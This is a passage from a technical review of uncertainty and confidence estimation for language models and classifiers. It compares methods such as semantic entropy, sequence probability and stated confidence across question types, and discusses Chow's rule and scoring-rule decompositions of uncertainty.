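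These results fit those from GPT-4o-mini, whose stated confidence was the best text-only estimator on multiple-choice questions but not on open ones. However, BAS depends on the confidence values as well as their order, so a model can rank its answers perfectly and still have a very low BAS. The SimpleQA results therefore show that users shouldn't take the stated numbers at face value, but the numbers may still be useful for ranking answers. Wu and colleagues report that recalibration and asking for several candidate answers can both improve reliability.

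### Which models are missing

The two studies with detailed rankings of many estimators mostly used models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Ou and colleagues tested newer models with written reasoning, but on only three datasets. The BAS study included larger models and a dedicated reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, but tested only stated confidence. None of the four studies covered the leading models of late 2026, so their rankings may not apply to those models.

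Some rankings probably change with scale. P(True) was close to random in most of the LM-Polygraph tests, but Vashurin and colleagues cite earlier work in which it beat sequence probability on models with at least 70 billion parameters. Accuracy also matters, because a model that gets most PreciseWikiQA questions right makes different mistakes from one that gets 93% of them wrong. An estimator that catches the weaker model's mistakes may miss the stronger one's.

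Sequence probability and CCP need token probabilities, and AttentionScore needs the model's internal attention weights. A company that offers its model only as an online service may provide neither. Users would then be limited to agreement methods, stated confidence and simple signals such as length. They could not use CCP, the estimator with the safest record in the tests by Agnimo and colleagues.

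A useful next test would compare agreement methods and stated confidence on the same current reasoning models. The tasks would include faithfulness to a document and false premises as well as factual questions, mathematics and code. The test would also need to score the final answer separately from the reasoning, because the wording of a long chain of reasoning can vary between samples while the answer stays the same.

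## Why does a method that works on one task fail on another?

Each confidence estimator measures one kind of signal, such as low token probability or disagreement among samples, and works only on tasks where that signal accompanies mistakes. When a question has one right answer, varied samples suggest that the model is guessing, but when it has five, a model that knows them all will also give varied samples. The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment that changes the source of uncertainty and keeps the subject of the questions the same.

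### Three versions of each question

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 triplets of questions from MAQA, a dataset whose questions have several right answers. GPT-5 rewrote each question in three ways, and graduate students checked and corrected the results. In the table, the middle question comes from the paper and the other two illustrate the method.

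| Version | Source of uncertainty | Illustration | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Missing knowledge | Which side in the English Civil War supported King Charles I? | The Royalists |
| Several answers | Several valid answers, as well as missing knowledge | Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | Either faction |
| Ambiguous | A detail missing from the question | Which side supported the king in that war? | A request for clarification |

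For the single-answer version, the researchers picked one valid answer at random and had GPT-5 add a clue that fits only that answer. For the ambiguous version, GPT-5 removed a key detail from the single-answer question. Removing the detail was the hardest step to automate, and the students edited 218 of the 592 drafts and rejected 26.

The researchers tested 16 methods on five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They used four settings:

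- Missing knowledge: single-answer questions only.
- Several valid answers: only the questions that accept more than one answer.
- Ambiguous wording: ambiguous questions mixed with single-answer ones. A good score should be high for right answers to the clear questions and low for everything else.
- All sources: all three versions together.

The experiment isolates the source of uncertainty well but not perfectly. The smaller models do better on questions with several valid answers than on single-answer questions (Llama 8B got 76% of the former right and 69% of the latter). The models also almost never asked for clarification, so nearly every response to an ambiguous question counted as an error. Goloburda and colleagues say the models were given no instructions about asking for clarification, but their prompt told the models to provide only the answer, which discourages clarifying questions.

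### A different leader in each setting

The table shows PRR averaged over the five models, for rejection rates up to 75%. Monte Carlo sequence entropy averages the negative log-probability of several sampled answers. CocoaMTE multiplies the average entropy of the token predictions by how much the samples differ from the main answer.

| Method | Missing knowledge | Several valid answers | Ambiguous wording | All sources |
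|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | **0.644** | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| CocoaMTE | 0.605 | 0.413 | **0.453** | 0.400 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | **0.429** | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | **0.426** |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| DegMat, implication | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |

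A different method leads in each setting, but three of the leads are tiny. Semantic entropy leads by 0.004 when several answers are valid, CocoaMTE by 0.006 with ambiguous wording, and Monte Carlo sequence entropy by 0.001 when all sources are present. The paper gives no error bars, and leads this small could easily change with another set of questions. Semantic entropy and CocoaMTE lead their settings even though neither is the best method for any of the five models.

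The large falls are better evidence. When several answers were valid, semantic density dropped from first place to eleventh, and stated confidence dropped from second to last, with its PRR falling from 0.611 to 0.262. The PRR of stated confidence fell from 0.764 to 0.076 with Llama 70B and from 0.855 to 0.295 with GPT-4.1. The other methods also fell with GPT-4.1, so stated confidence was still within 0.001 of the best. The GPT-4.1 figures are imprecise because that model got only 28 single-answer questions wrong. Goloburda and colleagues don't explain why stated confidence fell so much more than the other methods.

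Every method's average fell when several answers were valid, mostly because of the larger models. The PRR of sequence probability dropped from 0.707 to 0.206 with Llama 70B, but barely changed with Llama 8B (0.594 to 0.585) and rose slightly with Qwen (0.539 to 0.550).

### Why several right answers look like ignorance

Suppose someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, and the model gives five suitable animals a probability of 20% each. Whichever one it names, the negative log-probability of the answer is ln 5, or 1.61. In general, $N$ equally likely valid answers give

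$$-\ln p(y\mid x)=\ln N.$$

If the question has one right answer and the model is guessing among five candidates, its answer again has a negative log-probability of 1.61, but only a 20% chance of being right. Sequence probability therefore gives the same score to an answer that is certainly right and one that is probably wrong.

Agreement among samples has the same problem. In both cases, two samples agree one time in five, and the semantic entropy is 1.61. Methods that combine probability with agreement gain little here, because both signals mislead in the same way. This problem does not arise on questions with one right answer, which is why DegMat and semantic density could lead on short factual questions.

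Ambiguous wording causes the opposite failure. If a user asks "When was that building constructed?" and the model assumes the Eiffel Tower in every sample, it will answer 1889 each time with high probability. Both signals then indicate confidence, although the question doesn't identify the building. Goloburda and colleagues found that Gemma's uncertainty scores were lower for answers to ambiguous questions than for wrong answers to clear ones.

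Moving the threshold cannot fix both problems, because a more lenient one accepts more of the valid but varied answers and also more of the confident answers to unclear questions.

### What the model's probabilities cannot reveal

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that the problem with several right answers affects whole families of methods. They call such questions ambiguous, though the wording may be perfectly clear. Each question has a true distribution $p^*$ over answers, and the model has its own distribution $p$. The total uncertainty splits into two parts:

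$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)=H(p^*)+\text{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p).$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures how widely the right answers vary, which training cannot change. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and is zero when they match. Tomov and colleagues want an estimator to track this divergence.

If only one answer $y^*$ is right, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the distance is $-\ln p(y^*)$. High entropy in the model's distribution then guarantees a minimum distance. With two candidate answers, for example, an entropy of at least 0.50 means that the model gives neither a probability above 80%, so the distance is at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

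Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because the model may put most of its probability on a wrong answer. But each such mistake adds a lot to the model's average loss, so a model with a low average loss cannot make many of them.

Neither guarantee holds when several answers are right. Suppose the model gives one third each to heat, fuel and oxygen. If the question asks for one component of the fire triangle, that distribution is almost exactly right. If only one of the three is right, the distance is ln 3, or 1.10. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish them. The same argument works for any distribution over $K$ answers. The true distribution might match it exactly, or might put all its probability on the model's least likely answer, which gives a distance of at least ln $K$.

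Ensembles have the same problem. If one model assigns all its probability to heat, another to fuel and a third to oxygen, they disagree as much as possible, yet their average matches the true distribution if the three answers are equally likely.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer distributions for 468 MAQA questions and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a similar dataset, by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. The table shows how often each estimator correctly ranked two questions by the model's distance from the true distribution, where chance is 0.5. Every row except the last uses Gemma 3 12B before instruction training.

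| Estimator | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Sequence probability | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SAR | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Trained probe on internal activations | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Most estimators were close to chance on MAQA. They did better on AmbigQA, partly because many of its questions have one dominant answer. Some estimators did worse than chance on the questions with the most varied answers.

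The contrast was sharper for larger models. Between the 1B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the answers, so variation in their samples does indicate ignorance, while a larger model's samples may vary because it knows several answers. This could also explain why the methods tested by Goloburda and colleagues lost most with the larger models, but neither paper tests that link.

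### From distance to wrong answers

The estimators may still be useful for abstaining despite these near-chance results. A model that always answers "heat" to the fire-triangle question is never wrong, so there is no reason to withhold its answer. But it ignores fuel and oxygen, so the paper's method would put its distance from the truth at about 1.9, compared with 1.1 for a model that guesses evenly among three answers when only one is right.

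Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, measured whether the answer is right, which is what matters for abstaining, and accepted any of the listed answers. With Qwen3 14B, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.64 on TriviaQA and 0.42 on AmbigQA, while sequence probability had 0.74 and 0.48. Both methods did clearly worse on AmbigQA but still far better than random rejection. The model also got many more AmbigQA questions wrong, so ambiguity may not explain the whole difference.

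The paper notes that sequence probability often beats semantic entropy on ambiguous data, and cites this as support for the theory. But sequence probability also did better on TriviaQA, where most questions have one answer, so ambiguity cannot be the only reason.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues then trained a second network to predict whether a question is ambiguous, and used its output to adjust the uncertainty score. In one version, this raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. It helped, for example, with the question of how many levels Pac-Man has. Both 256 and 21 are acceptable, because the game has 256 levels but stops getting harder after 21. The model answered correctly, but the system predicted a 74% chance of error when it used semantic entropy alone. Adding the ambiguity signal reduced that to nearly zero.

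It's less clear that detecting ambiguity caused the gain. The predictor was not very accurate (an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA), yet its predictions helped more than the true labels, which raised the PRR only to 0.47 and 0.67. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the predictor's output may also contain information about errors that is unrelated to ambiguity.

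### Mistakes that ensemble members share

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal an error only if some members don't make it. Suppose five networks are each wrong on 20% of inputs. All five would be wrong together on only 0.03% of inputs if their errors were independent, but on 20% if they all made the same errors. In the second case, their disagreement would be zero on every input they got wrong.

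Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them.

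*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) puts a number on the cost of such overlap. It asks small models for rough numerical estimates and finds a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. With $N$ estimates and a correlation of $r$ between their errors, averaging is worth

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent estimates. Thirty estimates from different models are therefore worth only about 1.65.

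*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model (90.5%). But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the models disagreed on nearly all the questions the vote got wrong. That disagreement might still have been a useful warning, but the benchmark's voting results don't test this.

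Repeated samples from one model are a more extreme case. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied "self-consistent errors", where a model gives the same wrong answer in its main response and in all 15 samples. The table shows how well four methods separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors, for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions from the SciQ dataset.

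| Method | AUROC, varied errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Sequence probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Trained probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy did worse on self-consistent errors almost by definition, since errors that do not vary cannot have high entropy. The other methods also did worse, which is more informative. So is the finding that self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models, although varied errors did. As models improve, agreement methods may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

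A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and their questions had just three wrong options. Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model's activations, which raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors in the table's last row from 0.79 to 0.87.

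These studies demonstrate shared mistakes in language models, but it is conjecture that shared mistakes also explain the earlier reversals. Dropout runs come from a single trained network, so an adversarial input that exploits a superficial cue could mislead all of them. For instance, if a network relies on word overlap, every run may conclude that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge". That would explain why dropout gained nothing on adversarial data, but not why it did worse than MaxProb. Varshney and colleagues attributed that loss to inaccurate individual runs, but this explanation is also untested.

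### Calibrators that learn the wrong regularity

A trained calibrator can learn any pattern that separates right from wrong predictions in its training data, including patterns that don't hold on other data. For example, a calibrator for the DNLI model could use only the predicted label and assign higher confidence to "entailment" (right 94% of the time) than to "neither" (76%). With 100 predictions of each kind, its AUROC would be 0.68. On a dataset where the two accuracies were swapped, its AUROC would be 0.32, worse than guessing.

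Varshney and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The calibrator trained on DNLI improved on MaxProb's AURC by 3.5 points in-domain but by only 1.2 out-of-domain, and it did 1.1 points worse on adversarial data. They note that "neither" predictions are less likely to be right, at least in-domain, but they don't report accuracy per label on the other datasets. We can therefore only conjecture that this pattern failed to transfer.

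Tan and colleagues show more directly that trained estimators lose accuracy on new data. They trained probes on either SciQ or TriviaQA and tested each on both. For self-consistent errors, probes did worse in seven of eight comparisons when they were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. With Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, for example, the probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.79 for the probe trained on SciQ. The experiment does not show which patterns failed to transfer, but label frequencies cannot be the cause because these questions have no fixed labels.

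### Unfamiliar inputs and hard inputs

Simple arithmetic shows why distance-based scores fail on familiar inputs. Suppose each input is a single number $x$ from one of two equally common classes, and the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centered at −1 for one class and +1 for the other.

| Input | Density of training data | Probability of the likelier class |
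|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | 0.242 | 50% |
| $x=3$ | 0.027 | 99.8% |

A density score would withhold the prediction at 3 before the one at 0, because training data are nine times rarer at 3. MaxProb correctly withholds the prediction at 0 first, since that prediction has only an even chance of being right, while the one at 3 is almost certainly right.

MaxProb fails on inputs that belong to neither class. Given an input from an unknown class at $x=10$, the classifier assigns it to the class centered at +1 with near-total confidence, while the density score correctly flags it as unusual. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that a softmax layer alone can detect overlapping classes, but that its confidence does not drop on inputs far from the training data. Real networks transform their inputs before the softmax, so their confidence sometimes drops on unfamiliar images,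 which may be why MaxProb was competitive in some new-class tests.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) separates the two signals for this reason. It measures unfamiliarity by the density of the network's internal representations and ambiguity by the entropy of its class probabilities, and it argues that one density model cannot be optimal for both. Entropy alone can't distinguish the two, because it can be high both for a badly written digit and for something that isn't a digit. When *probly* tests this method on abstaining, it uses only the softmax entropy, so the method's good abstention score on ImageNet is not evidence that density can find ordinary mistakes.

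The mechanism is certain in the example, and it accounts well for the reversal in the FD-Shifts image tests, where Mahalanobis distance was usually worst on in-domain images and often best on new classes. The explanation is more speculative for generated text. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers need not look unusual, since the same model produced both the wrong and the right answers. If so, we would expect AUROCs near 0.5. This does not explain why the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was far below 0.5 on RAGTruth, where more typical responses were more often wrong.

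### Long answers and sequence probability

If a model assigns every token a probability of 95%, a 5-token answer has a sequence probability of 77% and a 40-token answer only 13%.

Whether penalizing length hurts a score depends on the task. In RAGTruth, longer responses contain more errors, so a score that penalizes length has an advantage. In a test where longer answers are just as good, the same penalty ranks correct long answers near the bottom. It is a mathematical fact that the score falls with length, but how much this contributed to the poor results on long outputs in LM-Polygraph is less certain, because the longer outputs also came from different tasks than the shorter ones.

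Perplexity, which averages the log-probabilities over the tokens, avoids this penalty but can hide low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose a model is only 40% sure of a date. If it answers "1912" as a single token, its average token probability is 40%. If it writes a sentence with six other tokens, each at 99%, the geometric average rises to 87%, although the date is no more likely to be right. Sequence probability barely changes, from 40% to 38%.

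Goloburda and colleagues had models answer in one short sentence, and perplexity did worse than plain sequence probability in all four settings. Its PRR was 0.556 against 0.580 for missing knowledge, and 0.372 against 0.417 when several answers were valid. A plausible cause is that perplexity averages over all the tokens, which dilutes doubt about the key word, but they did not test this.

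## What does theory say about a best measure?

In theory, the best order in which to answer inputs is from lowest to highest expected loss. No method can find this order on every dataset, because computing the expected loss requires the true class probabilities, and a model has only estimates of them. Theory is more helpful on the narrower question of how to turn those estimates into a score for abstaining.

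### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs $c$. If the true probability of class $y$ for input $x$ is $p(y\mid x)$, the best prediction is the likeliest class, and its expected cost is

$$r(x)=1-\max_y p(y\mid x).$$

Chow's rule is to answer when $r(x)<c$ and abstain when $r(x)>c$. With $c=0.2$, the system answers only if the most likely class has a probability above 80%. The rule minimizes expected loss because each input adds $r(x)$ if the system answers and $c$ if it abstains, and the rule always chooses the smaller.

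*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) extends this to users who can't assign a loss to abstaining. Some set a maximum selective risk and want as much coverage as possible, while others set a minimum coverage and want the lowest risk. The paper proves that in all these cases it is optimal to rank the inputs by $r(x)$ and accept those below a threshold, if necessary choosing at random among inputs exactly on it. This holds for any loss and any fixed predictor, even a poor one, as long as $r(x)$ is the expected loss of that predictor's prediction. No other ordering has a lower expected risk at any coverage, so this ordering would dominate every confidence estimator.

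Even with this ordering, some accepted answers will be wrong. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of error on half of its inputs and a 40% chance on the other half. At 50% coverage, the best possible expected risk is 10%. The "perfect ordering" used to define E-AURC and PRR would have no errors until about 75% coverage, but it requires knowing which answers turned out to be wrong. A large gap between an estimator and the perfect ordering therefore does not mean that a better estimator is possible.

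### Why the rule does not give a best method

Every confidence estimator replaces $r(x)$ with an estimate, and even small errors in that estimate can change the order of predictions. If two predictions have true chances of error of 10% and 18%, an estimator that is 5 points too high on the first and 5 points too low on the second gives 15% and 13%, which reverses their order.

Whether a method's errors change how it ranks answers depends on the dataset. Sequence probability, for example, understates the chance that an answer is right when a question has several valid answers. This would do little harm to the ranking if every question in the dataset had the same number of equally likely valid answers. But when some questions have several valid answers and others have only one, sequence probability ranks many right answers too low.

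*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds could help a classifier that is overconfident about one class, but they can't correct errors that vary within a class.

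Unfamiliar inputs cause a different problem. If an input may belong to a class the model has never seen, the chance that the prediction $\hat y$ is right is

$$P(\text{known class}\mid x)\times P(\hat y\mid x,\ \text{known class}),$$

and a classifier's softmax estimates only the second factor. Suppose one image has a 10% chance of belonging to any known class, and the classifier gives its top class a probability of 99%. The prediction then has a 9.9% chance of being right. A second image certainly belongs to a known class, and its top class has a probability of 60%. MaxProb would answer the first image before the second.

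*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that this failure can be complete. For some distributions, Chow's rule applied to the known classes accepts every input the optimal rule rejects, and for others it rejects every input the optimal rule accepts, because those inputs are familiar but equally likely to belong to any known class. Distance-based scores carry information about the missing first factor, which fits their success on new classes in the image tests.

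Franc and colleagues also propose two ways to learn the order directly, by training an uncertainty score on labeled examples. One predicts the loss of each prediction, and the other minimizes a close approximation of AURC. They prove that both are Fisher consistent, which means roughly that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, they recover the order given by $r(x)$. A best method therefore exists in the limit, but only for the distribution the examples came from. Trained calibrators work on a similar principle, and the proof does not cover their performance on out-of-domain or adversarial inputs.

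Some users need much less than a full ranking of inputs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of $c=0.2$, it doesn't matter whether the top probability is 88% or 96%, since the system answers either way. An estimator can be optimal for this user even if it ranks the accepted inputs badly, and a user with a different $c$ might need a different estimator.

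### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

The expected loss also depends on how the answers are judged. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses this to derive a separate family of uncertainty measures for each loss.

A scoring rule $\ell(q,y)$ is the penalty for forecasting the probabilities $q$ when the outcome is $y$. If the true probabilities are $p$, the expected penalty is $L(q,p)$. The rule is proper if $L(p,p)\le L(q,p)$ for every $q$, so that no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. The expected penalty then has two parts:

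$$L(q,p)=L(p,p)+\bigl[L(q,p)-L(p,p)\bigr].$$

The first part remains even when the forecast is exactly right, and the second comes from not knowing $p$. For the log loss, the two parts are the entropy and the KL divergence that Tomov and colleagues used.

Because $p$ is unknown, an ensemble or a set of dropout runs has to stand in for it. Let $p_1,\dots,p_M$ be the predictions of the $M$ networks and $\bar p$ their average. Hofman and colleagues treat each network's prediction as a possible truth and average over them:

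$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m L(\bar p,p_m)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m L(p_m,p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\bigl[L(\bar p,p_m)-L(p_m,p_m)\bigr]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as a digit so badly written that people disagree about it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. The loss determines the formulas:

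| Loss | Penalty | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $-\ln q_y$ | Entropy of $\bar p$ | Mutual information: average KL divergence of the networks from $\bar p$ |
| Brier | Squared distance between $q$ and the outcome | $1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2$ | Average squared distance of the networks from $\bar p$ |
| Zero-one | 1 if the top class is wrong, otherwise 0 | $1-\max_k \bar p_k$ | Average gap between a network's top probability and its probability for the ensemble's top class |

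Disagreement between networks affects the measures differently. Suppose two networks each assign probabilities to two classes. In the first row below, they choose the same class but give it different probabilities. In the second, they choose different classes.

| Probability of class 1 | Log: total, epistemic | Brier: total, epistemic | Zero-one: total, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.562, 0.063 | 0.375, 0.045 | 0.250, 0 |
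| 90% and 10% | 0.693, 0.368 | 0.500, 0.320 | 0.500, 0.400 |

Zero-one epistemic uncertainty is zero in the first row because both networks choose the same class.

### Why abstention should follow total uncertainty

Hofman and colleagues prove that ranking predictions by their expected loss, lowest first, minimizes the expected area under the loss-rejection curve. With the zero-one loss, this area is AURC. Let $c_j$ be the expected loss of the prediction at position $j$, counting from the most confident. Then

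$$\text{expected area}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k c_j=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n w_jc_j,\qquad w_j=\frac1j+\frac1{j+1}+\dots+\frac1n.$$

The weights $w_j$ get smaller further down the ranking, so the sum is smallest when the predictions with the lowest expected losses come first. If the prediction at position $j$ has a higher expected loss than the one at $j+1$, swapping them lowers the sum by $(c_j-c_{j+1})/j$. Repeating such swaps sorts the predictions from lowest expected loss to highest.

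The next step is less secure because the true expected loss is unknown. Hofman and colleagues replace it with an expected loss computed from the ensemble's probabilities, which is total uncertainty. They recommend ranking answers by total uncertainty, computed with the same loss used to score them, and abstaining on the most uncertain ones. This ranking is optimal if the ensemble's probabilities are right, but if they are wrong, another measure may do better by chance or because its errors cancel out.

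When answers are simply right or wrong, the recommended score is the MaxProb of the averaged prediction. This justifies the simplest baseline in theory, but it doesn't determine whether the probabilities should come from a single network, an ensemble or dropout. The ensemble that did best for Pugnana and colleagues used a slightly different score, the average of the networks' own top probabilities. The two scores are equal when all the networks choose the same class.

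A small example shows how entropy can give the wrong order. The expected losses here assume that the predicted probabilities are correct.

| Prediction | Entropy (expected log loss) | Expected Brier loss | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

If the system may answer only one of these inputs, it answers the second when using MaxProb, with a 45% chance of error, and the first when using entropy, with a 50% chance. Over the two inputs, the expected AURC is 0.4625 with MaxProb and 0.4875 with entropy. But if the system reports the probabilities themselves and the user scores them with the log loss, entropy gives the right ranking, because the first prediction rules out one class completely.

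This conflict can't arise with only two classes, because all three measures of total uncertainty then fall as the top probability rises from 50%, so they rank predictions in the same order. The conflict is also rare when nearly all of the probability falls on two classes. On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues found that the top two classes held 98.9% of the probability on average, and the three measures behaved almost identically. This may be why *probly* found that the choice of measure mattered little for abstaining.

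Generated text has far more possible answers, so the choice of measure could matter more. By the same reasoning, if a question has one right answer, the matched confidence score is the total probability of all wordings that mean the same as the given answer. Semantic entropy instead matches the log loss. If several different answers are right, neither measure follows from the theory in this form, because the formulas assume exactly one class is correct.

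### Tests on three purposes

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, a later paper by the same three researchers, reports abstention results for random forests trained on two tabular datasets, CoverType (predicting forest type from map data) and Poker Hand. The researchers ranked the test examples by each measure of total uncertainty and calculated the area under the loss-rejection curve, where lower is better. They averaged the results over three runs.

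| Dataset and loss used to judge answers | Ranked by log measure | Ranked by Brier measure | Ranked by zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoverType, log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| CoverType, Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| CoverType, zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Poker Hand, log | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.764 |
| Poker Hand, Brier | 0.295 | 0.286 | 0.290 |
| Poker Hand, zero-one | 0.171 | 0.159 | 0.156 |

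The researchers present this as confirmation that the losses should match. The matched measure has the lowest score in only three of the six rows, though in the other three it is within 0.002 of the lowest score. The clear case is zero-one loss on CoverType, where entropy's AURC is 15% higher than the matched measure's, a difference several times the spread between runs. On Poker Hand, the zero-one measure beats entropy by 0.015, which is no larger than the spread between runs, and beats the Brier measure by only 0.003.

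The advice to use total uncertainty has stronger support. On Poker Hand with zero-one loss, the zero-one measure of total uncertainty scored 0.156, compared with 0.193 for its epistemic part and 0.236 for its aleatoric part. On CoverType, the total scored 0.204, the epistemic part 0.233 and the aleatoric part 0.225. The total had the best (lowest) score both times, but the epistemic part ranked second only on Poker Hand.

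The paper compares only the three epistemic measures for detecting unfamiliar images. Mutual information had the highest AUROC in all 23 combinations of datasets and methods. With an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers as unfamiliar was 0.872, against 0.868 for the Brier measure and 0.776 for the zero-one measure. The gaps were often larger for networks trained on ImageNet. With a Laplace approximation, the AUROCs on ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside the usual ImageNet classes, were 0.789, 0.713 and 0.678, in the same order.

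Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, cast doubt on the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the right choice for detecting unfamiliar images. They compared epistemic, aleatoric and total measures, using ensembles of ten networks on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections. An epistemic measure was best for only one pair. No epistemic measure was best for CIFAR-100 with LSUN, where Malinin and colleagues had found that disagreement, an epistemic measure, beat total uncertainty. The two studies used different networks and ensembles of different sizes, and neither tests which difference explains the conflict. When Schweighofer and colleagues added noise, blur and other damage to CIFAR-10 images, epistemic measures did best at intermediate levels of damage.

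In active learning, Hofman and colleagues again compared only epistemic measures, using six image datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they started with 100 labeled images and added 100 in each of 50 rounds. The zero-one measure reached a given accuracy with the fewest labels on all six datasets, although the paper shows this only as curves. The researchers attribute this result to labels being most useful where plausible models disagree about the class. If the models agree on the class and differ only in the probability they give it, as in the first row of the two-network example, a label adds little.

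Schweighofer and colleagues again got a different result. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, total uncertainty and average entropy both beat every epistemic measure they tested, including mutual information. Choosing images at random did about as well as the epistemic measures, and slightly better after 1,500 labels. They did not test the zero-one epistemic measure, so it may still be the best of the epistemic measures, as Hofman and colleagues claim, but neither paper shows that it beats total uncertainty.

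Schweighofer and colleagues also show that the score should match the model that gives the answer. They measured average accuracy over coverages from 50% to 100%. When the whole ensemble answered, ranking by the entropy of its averaged prediction gave 90.2%, while a score built around one member's prediction gave 89.5%. When only that member answered, the two scores gave 88.1% and 88.2%, respectively.

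### Specialized measures in practice

The theory assigns a measure to each purpose, but it assumes that a model can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this assumption in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* with 19 methods on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They ran each method with five random seeds and tried up to 14 ways of turning the method's output into a score.

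On ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were hardly separate, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for each of the 12 methods that produce both. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. Schweighofer and colleagues likewise found groups of highly correlated measures on familiar images, but much weaker correlations on unfamiliar ones. The two estimates may therefore be most distinct when the task is to recognize unfamiliar inputs.

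Measures built for one purpose performed differently across tasks. Mahalanobis distance was the best method for distinguishing mildly corrupted ImageNet images from clean ones, but by far the worst for abstaining, and it did not correlate with how much human annotators disagreed about an image. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest pairing it with an ordinary network's entropy, since the correlation between the two was only 0.15. However, Mahalanobis distance was the only method tuned on corruptions of that severity, and its lead disappeared at the next severity level.

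For abstaining, every method except Mahalanobis distance had an area under the accuracy-coverage curve above 0.91, and only a few beat the ordinary network. EDL and PostNet, which each train a single network to predict a distribution over class probabilities, were clearly best at separating right from wrong predictions by AUROC. They lost this advantage on the area under the accuracy-coverage curve because they were less accurate. Chow's rule applies to a fixed predictor, so it can't be used to decide whether a better ranking is worth a loss of accuracy.

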